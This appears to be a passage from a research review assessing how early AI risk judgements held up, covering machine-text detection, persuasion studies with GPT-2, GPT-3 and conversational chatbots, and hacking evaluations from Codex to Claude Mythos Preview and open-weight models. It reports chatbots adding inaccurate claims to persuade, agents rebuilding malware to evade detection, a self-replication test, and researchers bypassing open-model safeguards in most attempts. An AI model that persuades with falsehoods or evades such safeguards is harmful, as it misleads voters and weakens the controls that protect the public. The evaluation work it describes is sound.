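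Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, had 1,054 people rate short news items and found no reliable difference between their ratings of human and machine text. This is weaker evidence than the number of participants suggests, because humans wrote only about 2% of the items and the newest model tested was GPT-4o.

People who often use language models for their own writing can recognise machine-written text far better than people who don't. Russell and colleagues paid readers to judge 300 articles, half of them AI-written. Four people who rarely or never used models for writing caught 57% of the AI articles in the first batch and mislabelled about half of the human ones, but felt confident in their answers. Five frequent users caught 93% and rarely mislabelled a human article. The five's majority vote was wrong about one of the 300 articles. The frequent users noticed overused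 words such as "crucial", formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings.

Single experts were less dependable than the group. One of the five caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles but only 17% of o1-Pro's, and none of those that o1-Pro had disguised. Russell and colleagues recruited the group by looking for people like one reader who had done extremely well, so the group doesn't represent frequent users in general.

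The hope that the public would notice machine-written propaganda ended in 2020, when readers did no better than chance at recognising text from GPT-3. A newsroom or platform could still hire a panel of five experienced readers for important cases, but not to read every post on a social network.

### Looking at accounts instead of words

Solaiman and colleagues expected metadata, such as posting times and shared internet addresses, to remain central to fighting abuse however good the text became. In 2021, CSET similarly recommended going after the fake accounts and other infrastructure that spread a campaign's messages, instead of trying to determine who or what had written them, because GPT-3's writing blended in so well with human writing.

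This advice has also aged well because machine-written text has become normal. Huang and colleagues' detector flagged 23% of the prose passages in mathematics papers from August 2026, up from almost none before 2023. Recognising that a model wrote something is therefore weak evidence that its author is doing anything harmful, but a thousand accounts controlled by one operator are suspicious no matter who writes their posts.

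Text detection can still help when investigators apply it to a whole network of accounts. In 2019, the Middlebury team found that Grover missed most of the extremist text from its fine-tuned GPT-2 models but almost never flagged human writing. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that one or two flagged posts in a hundred would be reasonable grounds for suspecting a network. If the false-positive rate is 0.01% and errors are independent, the chance of two or more false alarms in 100 human posts is about 1 in 20,000. Today a flagged post could also come from an honest user who had help from a model, so investigators would need to combine flags with signs that the accounts are working together.

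The reassurance that OpenAI took from metadata has held so far, in that most known covert operations still reach few people. No one has tested how much metadata contributes to this. Dull posts would also fail to find an audience, and platforms don't publish the full details of their defences. OpenAI itself wrote that metadata was no panacea. An AI agent can vary its posting times and keep each fake person's habits consistent, which makes some of the old signals easier to fake. Its operator still has to obtain accounts, phone numbers and internet addresses.

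## Experiments on belief and persuasion

Readers may mistake a machine-written article for a human one without believing it, or believe it without changing their opinions. Since 2019 researchers have tested belief and persuasion separately, mostly by showing text to survey respondents and then asking them questions. Most readers found GPT-2's news stories credible but barely changed their views on policy. Text that argued for a position, first written by GPT-3 and later by chatbots that debate with people, had much larger effects.

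### News stories about a North Korean ship

Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) ran three experiments for *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain had carried out the surveys that OpenAI cited when it released GPT-2, and Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI. The researchers gave GPT-2 the first sentence or two of a New York Times article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and had it write the rest.

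For the first experiment, they recruited about 500 people for each of three model sizes on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read either the real article or one of GPT-2's versions and rated it very, somewhat, not very or not at all credible. Between 100 and 125 people read each story. Solaiman and colleagues report that readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 credible about 66% of the time. The figure was about 75% for the two larger versions, which was statistically similar to the real article's, and one story from the 774-million-parameter version scored higher than the real article.

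These figures describe GPT-2 at its best, because the researchers kept only the three or four most readable stories out of every 20. They wanted to imitate a propagandist with good English and some time to spare. They rejected stories that contained grammatical or factual errors or went off topic, such as one that turned into a recipe for Easter cake. The appendix to *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* gives two examples of mistakes that led to rejection: a congressman who chairs a committee that doesn't exist, and a claim that "DPRK" is the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. But the appendix also lists the stories shown to readers, and both mistakes appear in those from the smallest model.

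The second experiment examined political loyalties, and found that readers' partisanship affected how credible they thought a story was.

For the third experiment, OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model size, and nobody selected among them. A program removed stray advertisements and similar unwanted text. For every size, 200 people read one story each and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity. Kreps and McCain combined these ratings into a score from 1 to 10. OpenAI relied on the average scores in November 2019.

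Readers gave even unselected text the benefit of the doubt. Many wrote that they couldn't follow a logical thread, and one complained that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some suspected fake news, but none suggested that a machine had written the text. Perceived accuracy varied more across model sizes than perceived believability or clarity did. People who noticed inaccuracies often explained them away because the story sounded plausible.

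Kreps and colleagues also asked people in the first experiment, before and after they read a story, what they thought of North Korea and how serious a threat its nuclear weapons were. The answers hardly changed. This is weak evidence about persuasion because the stories continued a news report and did not argue for any policy. Someone who fully believed the story about the ship would have had little reason to revise an opinion about nuclear weapons. The questions also offered only three or four answers, so a small shift in opinion could easily go unrecorded.

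Kreps and McCain did not find the result reassuring. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, they pointed out that Russia's Internet Research Agency had tried to entrench Americans' attitudes in 2016 rather than change them. They also worried that propagandists could use GPT-2 to produce so much noise that citizens would stop listening. A survey that measures changes in opinion would miss both kinds of harm.

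### Why three model sizes could not show diminishing returns

Solaiman and colleagues wrote that the Cornell work had highlighted "diminishing returns to larger models" in people's ability to detect machine text. Each step up roughly doubled the model's size, but the average score rose by 0.65 points from the 355-million-parameter version to the 774-million one, and by only 0.19 from there to the full model.

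Two steps are very few to infer a trend from, and 200 readers per model are too few to measure the steps precisely. If individual readers' scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.4 points on each step and about 0.7 on the difference between the steps. The observed difference was 0.46, so the gain from doubling the model might not have shrunk at all. Kreps and McCain reported that the gap between the two largest models was not statistically significant, but expected it to become so with more respondents.

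The measure also had a ceiling. In the first experiment, about a quarter of readers did not find the New York Times's own article credible, so even a perfect imitation would have scored around 75%. The two larger versions of GPT-2 had already reached that level. A model that could write flawless stories of any length at the first attempt would have scored about the same, so the test would not have detected the improvement.

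Selecting the best stories pushed the scores towards this ceiling. If researchers keep three stories out of 20, a model that writes only three good ones can score as well as a model that writes 20, even though a propagandist would much prefer the second. The automated experiment avoided this problem, but Kreps and McCain's 2019 write-up gives no score for a real article, so readers can't tell how close the full GPT-2's average of 6.91 came to the ceiling.

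OpenAI's 2020 test of GPT-3 had a similar limit. Readers' accuracy was already close to chance, so even a much better model could hardly have lowered it. To track further progress, researchers needed a measure that could still rise, such as the share of usable drafts or the effect on readers' opinions.

The finding that readers found the full GPT-2 only slightly more credible than the version half its size has *held*. The general claim that gains in credibility diminish as models grow was *unsound when made*. OpenAI did not rely entirely on that claim, since the same report predicted that people would find machine-written text increasingly hard to detect.

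### GPT-3 changed opinions when it argued a case

CSET surveyed about 1,700 people to test messages that GPT-3 wrote to persuade readers about withdrawal from Afghanistan and sanctions on China. The researchers selected which messages to show. CSET reports that the share of people opposed to the sanctions doubled after they read five of these messages.

How much a doubling matters depends on the starting point. A rise from 10% to 20% changes the answers of one person in ten, while a rise from 30% to 60% changes three in ten. People also tend to be easier to persuade on subjects they think about less, and many Americans probably had no firm opinion on sanctions. Still, the survey showed in 2021 that a person working with GPT-3 could change what respondents said about a policy.

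Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared propaganda written by GPT-3 with real propaganda. They took six articles from covert campaigns that journalists or researchers had traced to Iran or Russia. One claimed that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians, and another that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the article's main point and three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects as examples of style, then had it write three articles. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 American adults, who gave their views on four topics without reading anything and on the other two after reading an article about each.

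| What respondents had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the main claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, without selection by content | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, leaving out two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from a prompt in better English | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best of GPT-3's three articles on each topic, from the better prompt | 52.7% |

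GPT-3 achieved more than four-fifths of the original propaganda's effect with almost no human work. A person who removed the two failures or improved the prompt could narrow the remaining gap to within the survey's margin of error. The highest figure is less reliable because Goldstein and colleagues used the survey results to pick the best article on each topic, and some of those articles probably scored well by chance. A propagandist would also have to test articles on real readers before knowing which to use.

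Respondents answered immediately after reading, and many had probably never heard the claim about Saudi Arabia before. Some may have been repeating what they had just read without much conviction. The experiment can't show how many would have agreed a month later, or how many would have read the article without being asked.

Only 38.7% of respondents found the original propaganda trustworthy, yet it nearly doubled agreement with its claims. Readers of GPT-2's stories, by contrast, had found the text credible without changing their views. Credibility ratings are therefore a poor substitute for measuring persuasion directly. GPT-3's articles were rated at least as trustworthy and well written as the originals, so the early finding that readers consider machine-written text credible has held.

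Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, tested whether people could tell true tweets from false ones. Williams and colleagues report that the 697 respondents, from five English-speaking countries, scored 0.92 out of 1 at recognising false tweets by humans and 0.89 at recognising false tweets by GPT-3. The difference is statistically clear but small, and respondents recognised most of the false tweets from either source. GPT-3's accurate tweets were also easier to understand than people's, so the model could help a public health campaign too.

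Even when it was published, the Cornell result did not justify concluding that machine-written text fails to change minds. Kreps and colleagues had tested one news event and text that did not argue for anything. CSET published contrary evidence about six months after their paper appeared.

### Larger models add little to a single message

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) later tested the idea of diminishing returns properly in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. They used 24 models, ranging from one with 70 million parameters to GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, to write 720 messages of 150 to 250 words on ten American policy issues. In April and May 2024, they compared people who had read one message with people who had read none, in a sample of 25,982 adults.

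A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 percentage points towards the position it supported. This figure measures the change in average agreement, whereas Goldstein and colleagues measured the share of people who agreed, so the two results are not directly comparable. A tenfold increase in parameters added about 2.9 points on average, but most of that gain occurred among the smaller models. Models with only 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as the two leading ones, and no model's messages were significantly more persuasive than those written by the researchers. The best-fitting curve implied that a model ten times the assumed size of the leading ones would add less than one point.

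The likely explanation is that small models often failed to write coherent messages. Hackenburg and colleagues scored whether each message was legible, kept to the subject and argued for the assigned side. Once they adjusted for this score, size no longer predicted persuasion. The leading models already had perfect scores, so they could not become more persuasive by becoming more coherent. This suggests that incoherence limited the persuasiveness of early models, but that developers had removed most of this limit by 2024.

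Diminishing returns have proved real for single messages, although the 2019 evidence could not establish them. Hackenburg and colleagues used a control group, measured opinion directly and tested models of many sizes, but they did not train any of the models to persuade. In an earlier version of the paper, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), they estimated a ceiling of about 12 points and warned that training for persuasion might raise it.

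Other experiments confirm that single messages can persuade. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 4,829 people and found that messages written by language models shifted attitudes even on divisive policies, including an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax. Tailoring messages to the reader seems to add little. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 information about each person and found that the tailored messages were not significantly more persuasive than a generic one.

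### What made chatbots more persuasive

Almost all the early experiments had people read text rather than converse with a model. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 models. Each chatbot argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues. The conversations averaged nine minutes and about seven turns, and the researchers measured participants' agreement with the position before and afterwards. The research team included members of the UK government's AI Security Institute.

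They varied the format, the model, its training and its instructions to find out which changes made the most difference.

| Change | Gain in persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.9 with GPT-4o, 3.6 with GPT-4.5 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion | 2.3 for open models, 0.6 for companies' models |
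| Telling the chatbot to argue with facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Giving the chatbot or its training process information about the person | 0.4 |

GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than with its static message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that interaction was not clearly better than a generic message. The two results may not conflict, because a gain of three points is hard to detect without a very large sample.

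Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the predictor picked one. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning the open models to imitate the most persuasive conversations produced no significant gain. A propagandist with a small model could therefore gain more from this method than from renting a much larger model, and would avoid the safeguards of the company that runs the larger one.

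The most persuasive chatbots also made the most factual claims. Each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions. The researchers assigned the instructions at random but did not directly control the number of claims, so other features of the conversations may have contributed to the persuasion. Still, instructing a chatbot to use facts worked better than instructing it to tell stories or appeal to the other person's moral values.

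This helps explain why model size is a poor guide to persuasiveness. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed in the training OpenAI gave them after they had learned to predict text. The gap in persuasiveness between them was larger than the estimated gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a strong correlation between a model's general ability and its success at persuasion across nine controversial topics, with reasoning models doing best. General ability now depends heavily on later training, so this result fits the finding that size alone adds little.

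An evaluator who tested only single messages in 2024 could have correctly reported that the leading models were barely more persuasive than much smaller ones. Testing the same models in conversation would have made that reassurance out of date.

### More facts, more of them false

Changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues' automated fact-checker rated 81% of 466,769 claims across all conversations as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. When the researchers told the March 2025 GPT-4o to rely on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell by a similar amount. Using the persuasion predictor to choose replies lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 percentage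 points.

The false claims were probably a by-product of having to keep producing facts, because a chatbot seems to run out of good ones. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its claims became slightly less accurate, but the model did not become significantly more persuasive. David Rand of MIT, who worked on the study, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth."

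Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive conditions combined had an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. These inaccuracies probably wouldn't deter a propagandist any more than earlier models' invented facts did.

Telling a model to be truthful doesn't fully prevent inaccurate claims. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai noted that chatbots in an election study spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

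### Voters and real elections

In that election study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had people talk to chatbots before real votes. Each chatbot argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. A fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Conversations of three to five rounds shifted support for candidates more than researchers usually observe from video advertisements. Chatbots also moved people towards candidates they had opposed, although voters usually have firmer opinions about presidential candidates than about obscure foreign policy.

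Part of the effect lasts for weeks. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that about a third of the initial shift remained when Lin's team contacted people again weeks later. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on policy views remained after a month. The initial effect was roughly 10 points, so about 4 points remained from a single conversation.

Participants in Lin and colleagues' study knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, and a chatbot that hid its purpose might be more persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT spent three rounds trying to correct respondents' misconceptions about economics, and it was less persuasive when they had reason to think it was politically biased. Warning people about a chatbot's political bias may offer some protection, but someone running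 a covert campaign would not give that warning.

The greater difficulty is getting people to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants a fixed fee and let them leave after two turns. Most stayed longer, which suggests they found the conversations interesting, but they had already agreed to do a survey. The researchers doubted that people would choose to have long, demanding political discussions outside the study. In Chen and colleagues' test with real advertisements, finding someone willing to talk cost far more than running the chatbot.

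A chatbot loses its overall advantage over a written message if too few people complete the conversation. A chatbot that is 52% more persuasive has the same total effect as the message if about two-thirds as many people complete the conversation as would read the message. If the chatbot is 41% more persuasive, the figure is about 71%. The conversations took nine minutes, while a social media post takes seconds to read, so a propagandist who has to attract strangers may do better with posts.

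People already use popular chatbots without being paid to, so whoever controls one has an audience that covert operations have mostly failed to find. Just before the American midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of people were asking chatbots for election information. Some of the chatbots got facts about voting wrong or recommended candidates.

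CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns that used AI text messaging before the midterms to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. The claim that chatbots have little effect on real elections remains untested, because a fair test would have to follow voters who encountered a persuasive chatbot in ordinary life and compare them with similar voters who did not.

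## Expert tests of hacking ability

Hacking is easier to score than persuasion because an attack on a test computer either works or fails. In OpenAI's early assessments, its staff in 2021 and outside security experts in 2022 and 2023 tried its models on separate parts of an attacker's job, and mostly described what they saw instead of scoring the results. They found that the models added little to the tools hackers already had. By 2026, other testers were scoring models on whole simulated attacks, and the best models completed some of them without help.

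### Codex and its hazard table

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned on public code. OpenAI assessed its risks using hazard analysis, a method from industries where a failure can kill people. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues explain the procedure in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022). Analysts list what could go wrong and rate each hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its likelihood from A (frequent) to E (improbable). A table then shows whether the company may accept that combination.

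Nobody knew how likely these hazards were with a model like Codex, so OpenAI first tested the model's abilities and used the results to estimate the likelihoods. Codex could keep track of two or three related variables but struggled with four or more. It wrote poor code for programs that do several things at once, and it had trouble with long instructions and with anything larger than a single module.

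One hazard was that someone could use Codex to build a weapons system. OpenAI rated it 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could not go beyond "tightly specified, constrained problem instances or narrow tasks". The table allows a company to accept a 1E risk after a management review. If that limit on Codex disappeared, the rating could rise to 1D, one step more likely, where senior managers would have to decide, or to 1C, where the company would have to stop operations. OpenAI listed continuous testing of Codex as the way to check. Its guide gave numerical probabilities for the likelihood levels, but OpenAI did not always have the data to calculate them for something as new as Codex, so two analysts could have disagreed about when to change the rating.

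OpenAI's security tests of Codex gave similar results. Codex could write parts of malicious programs, such as code that encrypts files, but was not good at writing complete ones. It was worse at finding vulnerabilities than even rudimentary scanning software, and the testers found no case where it was better or faster. OpenAI concluded that Codex models "do not materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development".

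Along with this conclusion, it predicted that more powerful models would bring further advances, and that sufficiently capable ones would excel at finding flaws that scanners miss because spotting them requires knowing what a program is for. It also named a possible exception, malware that keeps changing its own code to avoid detection, and said that access limits and monitoring could manage this "in the near term". The exception later mattered, because the Russia-linked spies whom Anthropic caught in 2026 had AI agents rebuild their malware until security products no longer detected it.

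### What security experts found in GPT-4

OpenAI contracted security experts to test GPT-4 and summarised their findings in the model's March 2023 system card. GPT-4 could draft realistic phishing messages if the user supplied background about the target, and one expert used it to write emails aimed at employees of a particular company. It struggled to list targets and to use recent information, so it was not a ready-made upgrade for phishing. It could also explain some vulnerabilities in short pieces of code, and OpenAI thought it might speed up tasks such as reading logs.

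GPT-4 performed poorly when the experts asked it to build exploits, which are programs or inputs that take advantage of a vulnerability. OpenAI judged that it did not improve on existing tools for reconnaissance (gathering information about a target), exploitation or moving through a network, and that it was less effective than those tools at finding new vulnerabilities. OpenAI blamed these weaknesses on GPT-4's hallucinations and limited context window.

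These causes probably don't explain everything. OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. It solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones. These problems fit easily in its context window, so GPT-4 must have failed most of the hard ones for another reason, probably because it was not yet a good enough programmer. Building an exploit is often harder than solving a LeetCode problem.

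The system card describes one test of GPT-4 as an agent. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could gather resources and copy itself to new computers. The center ran GPT-4 in a simple loop that let the model run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. One of the tasks was a phishing attack on a particular person. GPT-4 was ineffective overall, but the testers could not fine-tune it and did not have the final version, which had a longer context window and solved problems better.

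OpenAI concluded only that hackers would gain little from GPT-4 beyond what their existing tools gave them. It warned in the same document that GPT-4 continued a trend towards making some steps of an attack cheaper.

### What happened to each limit

GPT-4's standard context window held about 8,000 tokens, or several hundred lines of code. Large programs have millions of lines. The window of Claude Fable 5 is about 120 times as long, but it still can't hold the source code of a web browser. Developers got around this limit with software that lets a model search a large program and open only the relevant files. When the window fills up, the software can replace the earlier work with a summary, which developers call compaction. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes simulated attacks in which models used up to 100 million tokens this way, a hundred times what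 Fable 5's window holds.

Models still invent facts, but this does less damage in hacking than in most other work, because an agent can check a suspected vulnerability by trying to exploit it on a test copy of the program. If the vulnerability isn't real, the attempt usually fails. GPT-4 could not run this check when an expert typed in some code and read the reply. Part of the improvement came from letting models run programs, and part from making them good enough at writing exploits that a failed attempt suggests the vulnerability isn't real.

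Tool use also undermines OpenAI's 2023 comparison of GPT-4 with existing hacking tools, because today's agents operate those tools. In the simulated attacks, the models had access to Kali Linux, a free collection of security programs, and some more specialised software. A model that is worse than a scanner at scanning can still be useful if it can run the scanner at the right time and act on the results. Similarly, web search fixed much of GPT-4's trouble with recent information without any change to the model.

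The last limit was a lack of persistence, which mattered most in the Alignment Research Center's test. The arithmetic that made long articles difficult for GPT-3 also applies to long attacks. If an attack has 32 steps and a model succeeds at each one 90% of the time, it completes all of them about 3% of the time. At 96% per step it completes the attack 27% of the time, and at 98%, 52%. This formula underestimates the success of real agents, which can go back and retry a failed step, but a small gain at each step can still turn a model that almost never finishes into one that often does. Better surrounding software helps by keeping notes and allowing retries, but the model still has to notice that something went wrong and think of another approach.

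### The same tasks, one model after another

Testers need to give many models the same tasks to compare them directly, so expert impressions of GPT-4 can't be compared directly with a test of a 2026 model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. Most of its tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI sorts the tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them, from some technical background with little knowledge of security to ten or more years as an expert.

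According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks. No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks. There are few such tasks (only 8 in the 70-task version that AISI uses for historical comparisons), so the rise from zero is more informative than the exact percentage.

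AISI also estimates time horizons for hacking, using the method METR applies to software tasks but requiring 80% success instead of 50%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 it thought the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Mythos Preview completed every attempt at the six longest tasks, each of which AISI estimated would take an expert at least eight hours, so the test could no longer measure the model's full ability.

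AISI gave every model the same simple agent software and the same limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, so the rise in scores must come mostly from the models. Better software and larger token budgets add to that improvement. AISI thinks this setup understates what the newest models can do, and that without the token limit their success rates would be too high to calculate a horizon.

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, that the length of hacking tasks models could complete half the time had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from early 2026, reached about three hours. Projecting back at the faster rate gives about nine minutes for the best models at the start of 2024. This rough figure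 is consistent with GPT-4 being able to explain a short piece of code and not much more.

Cybench is a public test made up of 40 professional-level challenges from four hacking competitions. Its makers chose the challenges in 2024 to cover a wide range of difficulty. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was scoring close to the maximum.

Capture-the-flag challenges test skills one at a time, so AISI also built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. That result was outdated within weeks, when AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview that finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation, involving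 industrial equipment, that the earlier one had always failed.

These simulated networks are easier targets than many real ones. They have vulnerabilities built in, nobody defends them, and a model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. The model also starts inside the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. OpenAI's 2023 judgement about moving through networks therefore no longer holds for weakly defended networks, and AISI's simulations have not tested whether it holds for well-defended ones.

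### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain why in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They call Mythos Preview the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help, and they expected other companies' models to gain this ability soon. Anthropic therefore used a programme called Project Glasswing to give the model to selected organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix vulnerabilities before attackers had similar models. The participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

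OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 partly on the understanding that it was no better than existing hacking tools, but three years later a competitor held back a model because it was much better than such tools.

Some sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's hacking ability to promote it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence in June and treated building exploits separately from finding vulnerabilities. It combined about fifteen tests of exploit building into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

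The sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview without causing any catastrophe. Epoch AI found that the scores were similar partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 in ability. Others had used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, the same problem that the Cornell credibility surveys had in 2019. Newer and harder tests showed a large gap between the two models.

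The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is harder to interpret. Twenty-one organisations in Project Glasswing recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But the programme included up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws if as much had been spent on running it. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI scanners when Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found flaws better than the earlier tools, but Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as good as elite human researchers.

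Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that the practical gain from Mythos Preview was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. Four of its five reports on curl were false, though the maintainers still thought the total number of false alarms was small. Fewer false alarms can matter a great deal because someone has to check every report.

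### How long the 2023 judgement lasted

The GPT-4 system card judged that GPT-4 added little to existing hacking tools. As far as anyone can tell from the experts' summary, this was accurate for GPT-4, but it gradually stopped being true of newer models. Models were completing expert-level challenges by 2025, and in September of that year Anthropic caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude for most of the work in a spying campaign. By April 2026, about three years after the system card, the judgement was plainly false for the best models when it came to building exploits.

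GPT-4's failure to build exploits was mainly due to the model itself, because later models succeeded with simple software and a modest budget. Its difficulties with recent information and with code too long for its context window were due as much to the software around it. An attacker in 2023 could have fixed some of these problems by connecting the model to a search engine or splitting a program into pieces. The system card does not say how much of this the security experts tried, so its description is best read as an account of GPT-4 in a chat window. GPT-4 with better tools might have done somewhat better.

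OpenAI's 2021 judgement about Codex became outdated in the same way, but OpenAI had warned that stronger models would do better. The 2023 findings about GPT-4's abilities, by contrast, are still useful. Later models can also write convincing phishing messages and explain vulnerable code, although developers train them to refuse obviously malicious requests.

### Open models and controlled access

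Many assessments from the GPT-4 era onwards have also relied for reassurance on the company's control over access to its model. The company can refuse requests, watch for abuse, ban customers or, as with Mythos Preview, choose who gets the model at all. None of this works on an open model, because people can train the refusals out of it and run it unobserved, and the developer can't take it back.

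AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open and closed models on the same hacking tasks in July 2026. It found that the open models trailed by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated the gap at 6 to 7 months, using Epoch's index of hacking tests. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap was broadly unchanged in December on three new simulations with stronger security.

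| Open model | Closed models with similar hacking ability | Lag | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), on single-skill tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on single-skill tasks, Opus 4.5 on simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
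| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights published November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 5 months | AISI |

Open models lag less in general ability than in hacking. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models in general ability in early December. On Epoch AI's estimate, using that figure to predict when an open model would match a closed one at hacking would have given a date about three months too early.

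The lag limits how long a company can rely on controlled access. Suppose it finds that its new model can build exploits, but judges the risk low because it vets its customers and bans abusers. Six or seven months after the model's release, attackers can download another model with about the same ability, so they no longer need to become customers. If the company published its assessment two months after release, its reasoning holds for only four or five months from publication.

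This happened to Mythos Preview. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai had a new model, GLM-5.3, that scored close to the best American models on hacking tests. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai was at first giving it only to selected security partners. GLM-5.3's weights were public by mid-September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. These researchers work for one of Z.ai's competitors, but AISI had also found that safeguards barely hindered its own tests of earlier open models.

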